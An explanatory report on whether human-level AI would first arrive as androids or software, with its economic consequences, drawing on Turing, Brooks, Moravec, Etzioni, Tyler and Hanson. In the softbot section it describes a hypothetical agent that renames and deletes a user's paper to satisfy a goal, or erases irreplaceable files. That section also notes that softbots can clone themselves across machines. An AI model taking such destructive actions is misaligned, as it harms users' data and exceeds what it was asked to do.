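# Whether the first human-level AI would be an android or software, and what follows for the economy

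## What is meant by an android, by software and by human level

Human-level artificial intelligence is a machine's ability to do what people can do. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what form it would first take. Some expected an android, a robot of roughly human shape and size whose own intelligence lets it do human work. Others expected software, a program with no body of its own that acts only through data and networks.

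The distinction matters to economists because software can be multiplied much faster than androids. Each android has to be built with its own motors, joints, battery and hands, and it can only be in one place at a time. Once a program is written, anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of it the same afternoon. If androids came first, the economy would gain workers in every trade, at the rate factories could build them. Software could add far more workers far sooner, but only for work that can be done through a computer.

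### Turing's choice in 1948

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described both options in a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery". He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace all the parts with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and some form of electronic brain. With the techniques of the day, the machine would be immense, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would also have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing thought would seriously endanger ordinary citizens.

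The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Turing called this plan "probably the 'sure' way of producing a thinking machine", but dropped it as too slow and impractical. Turing's alternative was to work on "a 'brain' which is more or less without a body", and he listed five fields for it: games such as chess, bridge and poker; the learning of languages; translation; cryptography; and mathematics. Most of these need little contact with the outside world, but Turing had doubts about learning languages, which seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. Language models have since learned languages from text. According to Brooks, games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI research in its first decade.

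In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He saw it as an advantage that the game draws a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities.

Supporters of either view can cite Turing. In 1948 he chose software because a laboratory could practically try it at the time, although he thought building an android was more certain to work. His choice was not a prediction that software would reach human level first.

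### Androids, programs and the cases between

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the usual reason for making an android look like a person, which is that a general-purpose robot will work in a world built for humans. It has to fit through the same spaces and reach into the same places as people, and it has to climb stairs or stay trapped on one floor. Several companies now make robots of this shape. In this report, "humanoid" means any such robot, whatever its intelligence, and "android" means a humanoid whose own intelligence is good enough for human work.

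Some arrangements fit neither definition neatly. A program in a data centre might control a robot over a network, as Turing imagined. Strictly, this robot is not an android, because its intelligence is somewhere else. For an economist, the location of the chips matters less than the fact that each robot still has to be built. A program might also direct people, for instance by telling a technician through a headset which valve to close. This program is still disembodied software, and the manual work it can get done is limited to what can be done by the people following its instructions, who have to be paid.

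Moravec expected the boundary between androids and software to fade. He thought reasoning programs would sometimes borrow robot bodies, and robot minds would sometimes "retire into large computers" for periods of intense thinking.

An android's mind is a program. Engineers who built an android able to do everything a person can do could copy that program onto servers and run it without a body. They would then have human-level software as well, unless the mind stopped working once it lost its body. The claim that it would stop is stronger than the embodiment thesis, which holds that general intelligence can *arise* only in a system that senses and acts through a body. So if androids came first, software would probably follow within months, but androids would not necessarily follow soon after software, since someone would still have to design the bodies, build them and get them to work.

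### Two senses of "human level"

A machine is human-level in the cognitive sense if it can do the mental work that people do, and in the full sense if it can do all the work that people do, including manual work.

Whether an android or software came first depends on which sense of "human-level" is meant, so two people could agree on every fact about today's machines and still give opposite answers. Disembodied software can never be human-level in the full sense because it has no hands. The first machine to qualify would have to be an android or a program that controls robots. In the cognitive sense, either form could come first, though software has the advantage of not needing a body.

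A 2026 dispute concerns whether AI has already reached human level in the cognitive sense. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of their case rests on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. If Chen and colleagues are right, software has already come first in the cognitive sense, but the question is still open in the full sense.

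### Definitions now in use

Most recent definitions use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most of them count only mental work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten abilities, worth ten points each, taken from a standard psychological model of human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one well-known version of that model lists sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. They left these out to test a system's mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. Almost the only movement left in their test is that of a mouse pointer, so a program with no body could score 100 percent.

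Google DeepMind's newest framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also lists ten cognitive faculties, but one of them, "generation", covers motor movements along with speech, text and computer control. It proposes comparing a system, faculty by faculty, with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. How much the lack of a body would lower a program's score depends on the tasks that testers choose.

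Forecasting surveys need a definition too, and here the differences are large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions use the full sense and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They leave aside work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury.

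The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, defines AGI to cover only non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task.

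| Definition | Does manual work count? | Standard to meet | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
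| AI Futures Project | No | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | In part | Percentile among adults with secondary education | None |

Subtracting the cognitive dates from the full ones doesn't show how long androids would lag behind software, because the dates come from surveys that aren't comparable. The 2026 panel expects AGI without manual work in 2050, three years later than the 2023 respondents expected machines to do every task, including manual ones. The surveys polled different groups in different years, and the panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists.

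The gap within the survey by Grace and colleagues is stranger. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the two medians are 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they note that people who got the occupation question had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. One guess is that "task" makes people think of desk work, while surgeons and truck drivers make them think of work that needs hands and eyes. The survey did not test this. Wording has large effects even within a single question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. These dates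 are weak evidence about timing, and the two from 2023 are old by now.

Whether existing systems count as human-level also depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves some caution, but it is hard to doubt that the result depends on the definition.

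The most useful distinction for economic questions may be Benjamin Todd's, in *Do we already have AGI?*, between AI that can do most economically important remote work and AI that can do most economically important tasks of any kind, including robotic manipulation, more efficiently than people. Todd expects huge revenues from the first kind, but "human economic obsolescence" only from the second.

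### Moravec's paradox

The two senses need separate names mainly because machines have improved at mental and manual work at different rates. The standard explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines.

Moravec's example was chess. By 1993 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, as long as someone typed in the moves. Almost any child can find the pieces on a real board and move them, but the only machines that could do this at the time were complicated and unreliable.

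Moravec explained this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. People do not notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it, so it feels difficult and looks impressive. In *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008), Moravec wrote that our ancestors needed recognition and navigation to find food and escape predators, while arithmetic was irrelevant to their survival. As a result, people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred, wired for calculation, could do in milliseconds.

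Moravec's paradox does not quite match the line between the cognitive and full senses of human level. Moravec counts seeing among the things that are hard for machines, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it as cognitive. Their results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, partly support Moravec, since it scored ten out of ten for mathematics but only four for visual processing. But its lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories, which Moravec's account of seeing and moving gives no reason to expect. Later models are stronger, so these scores show that GPT-5's abilities were uneven in 2025, not that AI has a fixed limit.

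Moravec's paradox does not imply that robots must be the last to reach human level. Moravec thought robots lacked computing power, and he expected commercial robots to lead to human-level machines.

### Marginal cost, complements and substitutes

Three terms from economics help to show what follows if one kind of machine arrives without the other.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Once a baker's oven is hot, another loaf costs some flour and a few minutes of work, while giving another person the recipe costs almost nothing. An android is like the loaf, since each additional one uses up materials and factory time. Copying a program is like sharing the recipe, but running it is more like baking, because every hour of its work takes chips and electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore included a limit on running costs in its definition, since a program that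 could do a lawyer's job for fifty times a lawyer's pay would change very little.

Substitutes are goods that can take each other's place, such as butter and margarine. When margarine gets cheaper, people buy less butter. Complements are goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink.

Software can substitute for one worker and complement another. A program that drafts contracts competes with lawyers who draft them, but a program that designs wiring plans in seconds may give electricians more work, because more projects reach the stage where somebody has to pull cable through a wall. An android that was human-level in the full sense could pull the cable too, so it would compete with electricians as directly as the contract program competes with lawyers.

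## The case that human-level machines would first be robots

Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec both thought human-level machines would be developed by building robots, but for different reasons. Brooks argued that intelligence has to grow out of sensing and acting in the physical world. Moravec argued that machines would acquire abilities in roughly the order in which animals evolved them, with human reasoning last. He also expected each generation of robots to sell well enough to fund the next. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without undermining the others. Even if a mind did not need a body, for instance, robots could still have come first because they attracted most of the money.

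### Brooks's layered robots

The mobile robots that Brooks was reacting against worked from a model of the world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) gives the example of Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a route through the model and then moved. Its makers simplified the room and used one of the most powerful computers they could get. Shakey was still very slow, because perception and model-building took up so much of the computing time.

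In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) explained that he gave his robots no internal model of the world because "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so he argued that a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. He therefore built his control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing a complete behaviour. To add an ability, he added a layer on top that could override signals in the layers below while they kept running. He called this design the subsumption architecture.

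The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, kept it from hitting things. This layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to get a direction. A second layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places. With only the bottom layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry off.

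A later robot, Herbert, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. The part of its program that found cans drove the robot until the arm was in front of one, but sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. The arm began to move once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert carried on as if it had found the can itself.

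This was a long way from human intelligence, and the title of the 1990 paper is Brooks's answer to people who said so. He argued that elephants' intelligence deserves study even though they can't play chess. But he believed he had found the foundation of intelligence in general. His "physical grounding hypothesis", a form of the embodiment thesis, holds that an intelligent system must connect its representations to the physical world through sensors and motors. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey must move boxes to reach some bananas, and the programmer describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description doesn't help a machine decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks concluded that "typed input and output are no longer of interest".

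Brooks supported the hypothesis with the timescale of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish and other vertebrates only 550 million years ago. Mammals followed 250 million years ago and humans, in roughly their present form, 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because moving about in a changing world and staying alive took far longer to evolve, Brooks inferred that this was the hard part and that abilities such as language and reasoning are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

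The same dates also fit the opposite conclusion. If reasoning is simple, perhaps engineers can start with it and skip the billions of years of evolution that came before it. Brooks raised this objection himself and replied that robots running on symbols performed worse than his own. That is a fair point about robots, but it isn't evidence about machines that only do mathematics or translate. His argument depends on the word "once", because reasoning may be simple in any case or only for a creature that can already see and move, and the dates don't show which. A year later Brooks also warned against copying biology too closely, because evolution builds on whatever worked before and its solutions may be far from the best ones.

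### What language models show about the embodiment thesis

Language models were already passing law exams by 2023, when Tan and Jaiswal (2023) restated the thesis in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They grant that programs without bodies have matched people in many single abilities, but argue that general intelligence cannot emerge without a body. One of their reasons is that good plans depend on physical detail. For example, a system cannot identify feasible routes if it has no information about headroom or how much weight a floor will bear.

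Their other main reason is that a sentence leaves out most of what it describes. Someone who asks "can I eat this banana?" may need to know whether it is ripe, belongs to someone else or is made of wax. They say that any explanation of ripeness ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.

That is true, but a machine can read what people with bodies wrote about eating bananas. The banana example shows that somebody must have had the physical experience behind the words, while the embodiment thesis requires the machine to have had it itself. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so a program that moved a simulated body around a simulated house would satisfy it. An economist would count that program as software, since it doesn't have to be built in a factory.

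Tan and Jaiswal also predict that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced that a system had general intelligence until it had successfully operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. Chen and colleagues did not wait for such a robot before announcing in 2026 that general intelligence had arrived, but Marcus's reply shows that the question is still in dispute.

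Language models are the best test of the thesis, because their developers trained them on text and gave them no body. Brooks accepted in 1990 that evidence could show his hypothesis to be false. In September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he admitted that the models had become proficient with language without the grounding in the real world that everyone had expected them to need. He called the change "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

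This counts heavily against the hypothesis as he first stated it. Typed input and output turned out to be enough for translation, for programming and for the full marks in mathematics that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. But the hypothesis is about *general* intelligence, so people who deny that today's models are general can still hold it. Brooks is one of them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, an annual review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) writes that language models have learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. He expects no AI system before 2030 to have the continuing existence of a mouse, for which no day repeats another, and no robot before 2048 to seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog.

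The remark about the next word describes how developers train the models, not what the models can do afterwards. The point about continuing existence is better, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but it is hard to see why a program would need a body to store them.

Since 1991 Brooks has called a robot *situated* if the here and now of the world directly influences its behaviour, and *embodied* if it has a body and gets immediate physical feedback from what it does. A machine can be either one without the other. He says a robot face that holds a suitable conversation is situated but hardly embodied. By the same standard, a program that handles live messages on a network is arguably situated without having a body. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar argument in reply to Brooks in the 1990s. If general intelligence does require contact with a changing world, software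 may be able to get it without a body.

### Physical skill is a separate matter

Supporters of embodiment can also point out that language models still have no physical skill. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She fumbles with the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long, although she can see as well as before and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

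Brooks concludes that companies cannot teach robots dexterity from video alone, which is how Tesla and the robot maker Figure planned to do it in 2025. A video records where the fingers went but not what they felt. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways of capturing them. People had developed telephones, cameras and writing to hear, see or read things at a distance or later. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch. The evidence from anaesthetised fingertips is good, although Brooks has a commercial interest in his conclusion, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does not build humanoids.

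They are evidence that physical work needs a sensitive body. That would be true even if software reached human-level cognition decades before any robot did. Only the claim that a *mind* needs a body implies that software cannot get there first. Brooks's account of touch even gives a reason to expect software to be early, because thousands of years of writing had already supplied the data for a language model, while the data for a dexterous hand still has to be collected.

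The two claims are easy to confuse because the same people have often held both, but Brooks's forecasts now separate them. He has worked on embodied intelligence for forty years, and he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" that humanoids will do people's manual jobs as well and more cheaply within decades. In the 2026 review he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

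### Moravec's four generations

Moravec's evolutionary argument is more a timetable than a claim about what minds require. An early version appears in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978). Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about the same to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and about the same again to reach humans. Technology had electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, on his reckoning, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another thirty-year step gave "truly smart machines by 2010".

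Moravec also found encouragement in octopuses. Their ancestors split from ours about a billion years ago, before brains existed, so octopuses evolved intelligence independently, as did some birds. He reasoned that if intelligence has evolved several times, it cannot depend on a wildly improbable step.

By the 1990s he had a method for estimating the computing power each stage would need, starting from the retina, the part of the nervous system that researchers understood best. He explained in Scientific American that the retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second in each. He knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's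 processing circuitry, so it should need about 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives the fullest timetable. Moravec expected "universal" robots, which would run different programs for different chores, to pass through four generations of about a decade each. The last column of the table compares his forecast with what had happened by 2026.

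| Generation | Years | Computing power | What would be new | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | General-purpose perception, handling and movement | Missed, and still missing in 2026 |
| Mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learning from reward and punishment on the job | Partly right, but mostly as training for set tasks |
| Primate | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | Rehearsing tasks in simulation and imitating people | Not yet due; companies are trying to teach robots by imitation |
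| Human | 2030–2040 | 30 million MIPS | Reasoning | Not yet due for robots, but software is well ahead of the date |

Moravec thought that first-generation robots might cook gourmet meals, tune up cars and help to assemble other robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026 or soon after, Brooks still reported no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. Brooks sets a demanding standard, but Moravec expected his first-generation robots, which he compared to reptiles, to climb stairs.

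Today's robots fit Moravec's description of the second generation only loosely. He imagined a robot that would make a few false starts in your kitchen and work out its own solution. Engineers do use rewards and penalties to teach humanoids to dance and turn somersaults, but according to Brooks the robots practise for one particular floor and cannot cope with an unfamiliar one. To teach a robot to handle objects, a person often guides it through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to mimic the examples.

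Lack of computing power did not hold back the first generation, the lizard-level robots. Moravec had estimated that they would need 1,000 MIPS, and by 2008, as he noted himself, a $1,099 Apple laptop reached about 10,000, but the robots had still not appeared. That year he raised the requirements to 20,000 MIPS for a lizard, 100,000 for a mouse, 5 million for a monkey and 100 million for a human. He kept 2040 as the date for human-level machines, which was 32 years away, the same interval as in the 1978 forecast.

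He said that if he were wrong, some animal or human skills would elude robots even after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. The laptop falls far short of that test, but it suggests that robots were held back by something other than speed, such as a lack of the touch sensing and data that Brooks describes.

Moravec's order of the generations has fared worse than his dates. He expected reasoning programs to keep improving while robots caught up with mammals, and to be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. The fourth generation would come from joining these programs to robots that already understood their surroundings. He doubted that the programs could succeed alone. Those of 1994 worked from small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them, and he estimated that AI had solved about one millionth of the problem. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists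 write for general readers, he compared robot control to muddy puddles that would slowly deepen, and asked "can pools be filled surface down?" to question whether reasoning programs could ever gain the same depth.

Language models did it by learning from enormous amounts of untidy text, which he had not foreseen. They can write, program and do mathematics, and none of this required first building a robot with the abilities of a mouse. Moravec's paradox would also lead one to expect this. If reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, they should master it first unless it depends on those harder skills, and so far it has not depended on them much.

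### Whether robots could pay for their own progress

Moravec's market argument does not depend on any theory of the mind. In 1994 he wrote that the best robots "cost as much as houses, but have insectlike intelligence", and that they were profitable in only a few niches. He thought those niches were enough to start the market. Each sale would support research, more people would buy the improved robots, and mass production would lower the price.

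Moravec knew from his own business experience how hard the first sales were. By 2008 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide, and their makers were struggling or defunct. Most of the robots followed wires under the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Newer ones needed no wires, but customers had to call in a specialist to change a route. Buyers also sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec decided that a robot had to be reasonably priced, easy for ordinary staff to set up, and reliable for at least six months. His company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen warehouse robots by late 2007.

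He expected a vacuum cleaner that could map a house to sell well enough to pay for one with arms for dusting and picking things up. Larger machines with stronger arms would follow, and eventually a universal robot. On Edge he predicted that robotics would become the largest industry on the planet. The information industry had only automated paperwork, he wrote, and "robotics will automate everything else!"

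The first step went very well. Brooks says in *Peer Review* that the subsumption architecture led directly to the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, a company he co-founded. By 2026 he could say that one of his companies had put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. If sales of simple robots could pay for the next kind, these sales should have been enough.

Tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners have yet to lead to a household robot that can deal with stairs, let alone one that can dust a shelf. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described the vacuum maker iRobot as bankrupt. One likely reason for the slow progress is that the steps toward a more capable robot vary in difficulty much more than Moravec supposed. A disc on wheels can clean a floor by bumping into things, and its makers learn very little about robot hands by making it cheaper or quieter. Customers who want a clean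 floor have no reason to pay for research on hands.

Robot bodies also get cheaper much more slowly than computers. Moravec counted on computing power improving a thousandfold every twenty years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift and move what people do, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter. That is a guess, and mass production could lower prices further, but nobody expects motors and gears to become a thousand times cheaper.

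Robots have done better at transport than at housework. Waymo's driverless taxis were operating in five major American cities in 2025, and the company planned to double that number in 2026. The taxis still need human support. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions across the city.

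Moravec expected sales of simple robots to pay for cleverer ones. With self-driving cars and humanoids, investors and companies that grew rich on software are paying instead, before the robots have earned much. Google owns Waymo, and Amazon owns Zoox, its nearest American rival. Venture capitalists and large technology companies provide the money for training humanoids, which Brooks puts at hundreds of millions or perhaps many billions of dollars. A humanoid that did steady paid work could still start the spiral Moravec described, but well after software had learned to reason.

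## The case that they would first be software

A programmer can change a program and run it again within minutes at almost no cost, and a program, unlike a robot, can't be damaged in a fall. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that these practical advantages let AI researchers do without robots. Later writers went further and predicted that the first human-level AI would be a program, though they disagreed about who would make it and how.

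### Etzioni's reply to Brooks

Brooks wanted researchers to build complete creatures that could cope with the real world, rather than programs that solved simplified problems. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers could pursue this aim without building robots, and that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research".

His alternative was to have programs act in software that people already used, such as databases and operating systems. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a 1994 report, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal explain why they counted UNIX, an operating system common in universities, as a real environment. A programmer decides in advance what can happen in a simulated room, but on a university network people log in and out, rename files and delete directories while the program runs, and no program can know the name of every file on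 every machine. Experiments there are also cheap, and another laboratory can repeat them by copying the software.

Etzioni and Brooks agreed that an intelligent program needs a real environment, but disagreed about which of that environment's problems a researcher could safely skip. Etzioni complained that Brooks's robots "tug AI toward a bottom-up focus", in which the mechanics of seeing and moving crowd out core problems such as planning when some of the facts are missing. Brooks thought nearly the opposite, because he considered seeing and moving the hard part.

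Etzioni was arguing about how to do research, and offered software as a "complementary" place to test ideas. He did not predict that software would reach human level before robots. Still, if experiments are quicker and cheaper in software, progress there should be faster.

### The Internet Softbot

Etzioni called his programs softbots, short for software robots. A softbot acts by issuing commands and gets information by reading the computer's replies. In UNIX, the command that compresses a file serves as a limb, or "effector", and the command that lists the files in a directory serves as a sense.

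The team at the University of Washington named its first softbot Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. A user could tell Rodney to watch a bulletin board for any post containing the word "bicycle", or to compress, at midnight, every file over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week.

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a version that could reach more of the internet. Its effectors included email, ftp for transferring files, and telnet for logging in to distant machines. Its sensors included archie, gopher and netfind, early tools for finding files, documents and people. If a user wanted the email address of a researcher called David McAllester, for example, netfind could look it up only if the softbot supplied his institution. The softbot would therefore first search bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester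 and get the institution from that. It planned these steps backwards from the goal, using descriptions of what each command required and what it would change or reveal. If a service was down, it looked for another way to reach the goal.

A softbot could also do damage. Suppose a user asked Rodney to find the file called "core-dump" and delete it. A careless planner could rename somebody's unfinished paper "core-dump", which makes the description true, and then delete the paper. To prevent this, the team had to distinguish between finding out that something is true and making it true. Etzioni and Weld also worried that a softbot told to free up disk space might erase irreplaceable files. They proposed that softbots refuse to make destructive changes, but they had not yet built this in.

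For an economist, the most important difference between a softbot and Brooks's robots is that a softbot could log in to a second machine, copy itself across and run there. As Etzioni and colleagues put it, "unlike hardware artifacts, a softbot can clone itself".

There was not yet much demand for clones of softbots like Rodney. University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* describes Rodney finding a person's email address and phone number. Etzioni admitted that a skilled hacker could do it slightly faster, and said the benefit was "simply not having to do it". Programmers had to write a logical description of every command by hand, and had covered little more than forty UNIX commands. Users made requests by filling in forms because the softbot could not understand ordinary English. Etzioni and colleagues knew this was a serious gap, because much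 of what a softbot might learn from, including the UNIX manual, was in English.

In *Moving Up the Information Food Chain*, Etzioni (1997) compared search engines to herbivores grazing on web pages, and softbots to carnivores that would feed on the search engines. This comparison treated search as a tool for an intelligent program, while others thought search itself would become the intelligent program.

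### Tyler's three clues

In an undated video, Tim Tyler asked what the "driving problem" would be for superintelligent machines, meaning machines more capable than people. A driving problem is the problem that first makes somebody pay for an invention, and it may differ from the invention's main use later. For example, the ancient Greeks developed water power to grind grain, and nuclear power came out of work on the atomic bomb.

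Tyler first considered who could afford the research, which would be expensive. He also estimated that people with supercomputers would get the hardware they need about ten years before people with desktop machines. Both points suggested that governments or large companies would build the first human-level AI.

The second clue was that the problem should have a short cycle of building and testing. Any intelligent machine needs some way to sense and act, but mechanical sensors and limbs are slow. A robot arm that takes ten seconds over each grasp can make at most 8,640 attempts a day, and it needs someone to pick up the objects it drops. Tyler saw no good reason for a machine's senses and limbs to reach far into the physical world when they could extend onto the internet and work at broadband speed. Better still, the machine could operate in a world entirely inside the computer, with no network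 to slow it down. His example was the board game Go, which is complicated enough to demand deep thought and which a program can play against itself very quickly.

The third clue was to aim directly at machines that design machines. Tyler thought progress would accelerate once intelligent machines did most of the work of developing their successors, so building a machine that could do this would solve most of the problem. He compared the task to that of a compiler, which turns a programmer's instructions into code a chip can run. He considered playing Go or the stock market mostly a distraction by comparison.

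Tyler thought the clues conflicted. Trading stocks makes money but teaches a machine little about designing machines, while compilers are close to that problem but very hard to sell. He expected money to determine who built the first superintelligence, and the other two clues to influence how it was built.

Tyler thought search companies were the most likely to build the first human-level AI. They had huge computers and research budgets, and an obvious use for a machine that understood questions. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay on the same website, adds that they had plenty of training data. Tyler thought stock traders were the next most likely. The essay cites James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by using computers to trade. It also rates traders' chances higher than the video does, calling a stock-market superintelligence "a fairly probable outcome".

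Tyler doubted that a government agency would build the first human-level AI. America's National Security Agency had the computers and some very clever staff, but he found it hard to imagine the agency submitting a budget proposal for a superintelligent agent. He thought the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, looked like "half-hearted side dishes". Companies had done most of the development in information technology, and he expected that to continue, but he did not include robot makers among his candidates.

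### What Google's founders expected from search

Google's founders had been saying much the same about their company for years. In an interview that Fortune dates to October 2000, Larry Page said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". He explained in the interview, which is on the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page* page, that the perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. Because almost everything is on the web, he said, it could answer practically any question, and he regarded that as obviously artificial intelligence. He added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now" but could get closer step by step.

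At Stanford in May 2002, a Google speaker made the bolder claim that a search engine able to answer any question "can do basically anything" (Stanford eCorner, *Envisioning the Future for Google*, 2002). That may be nearly true of a lawyer's or programmer's work, but it isn't true of a plumber's, which requires physical work as well as answers.

In *Turing's Cathedral*, the historian George Dyson (2005) described a visit to Google that year, when one of his hosts told him that the company was not scanning books for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson himself took search seriously because he thought that people often find it harder to say exactly what they are asking than to recognise a good answer. Unlike a conventional program, a search engine can take a vague question and match it to existing answers, using statistics about what links to what. He quoted Turing's 1948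 remark that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search".

These remarks show what people at Google hoped for, but not how a program would get from finding a page to understanding it. The one about scanning comes from an engineer whom Dyson does not name.

### Hanson's emulated brains

The economist Robin Hanson also expected human-level machines to be software. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an essay for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues that the best chance of building them within a century was to copy a brain without understanding it, rather than to design a mind.

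In brain emulation, technicians scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record the position and type of every part of every neuron. Researchers model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer then runs all these models together, and if the scan and the models are accurate enough, the simulation responds as the original brain would. Hanson thought that computers and scanners would be good enough in a few decades but that the models might take longer. By the end of 2006, Project Blue Brain, run by IBM and a Swiss university, had modelled only about 10,000 neurons from a rat.

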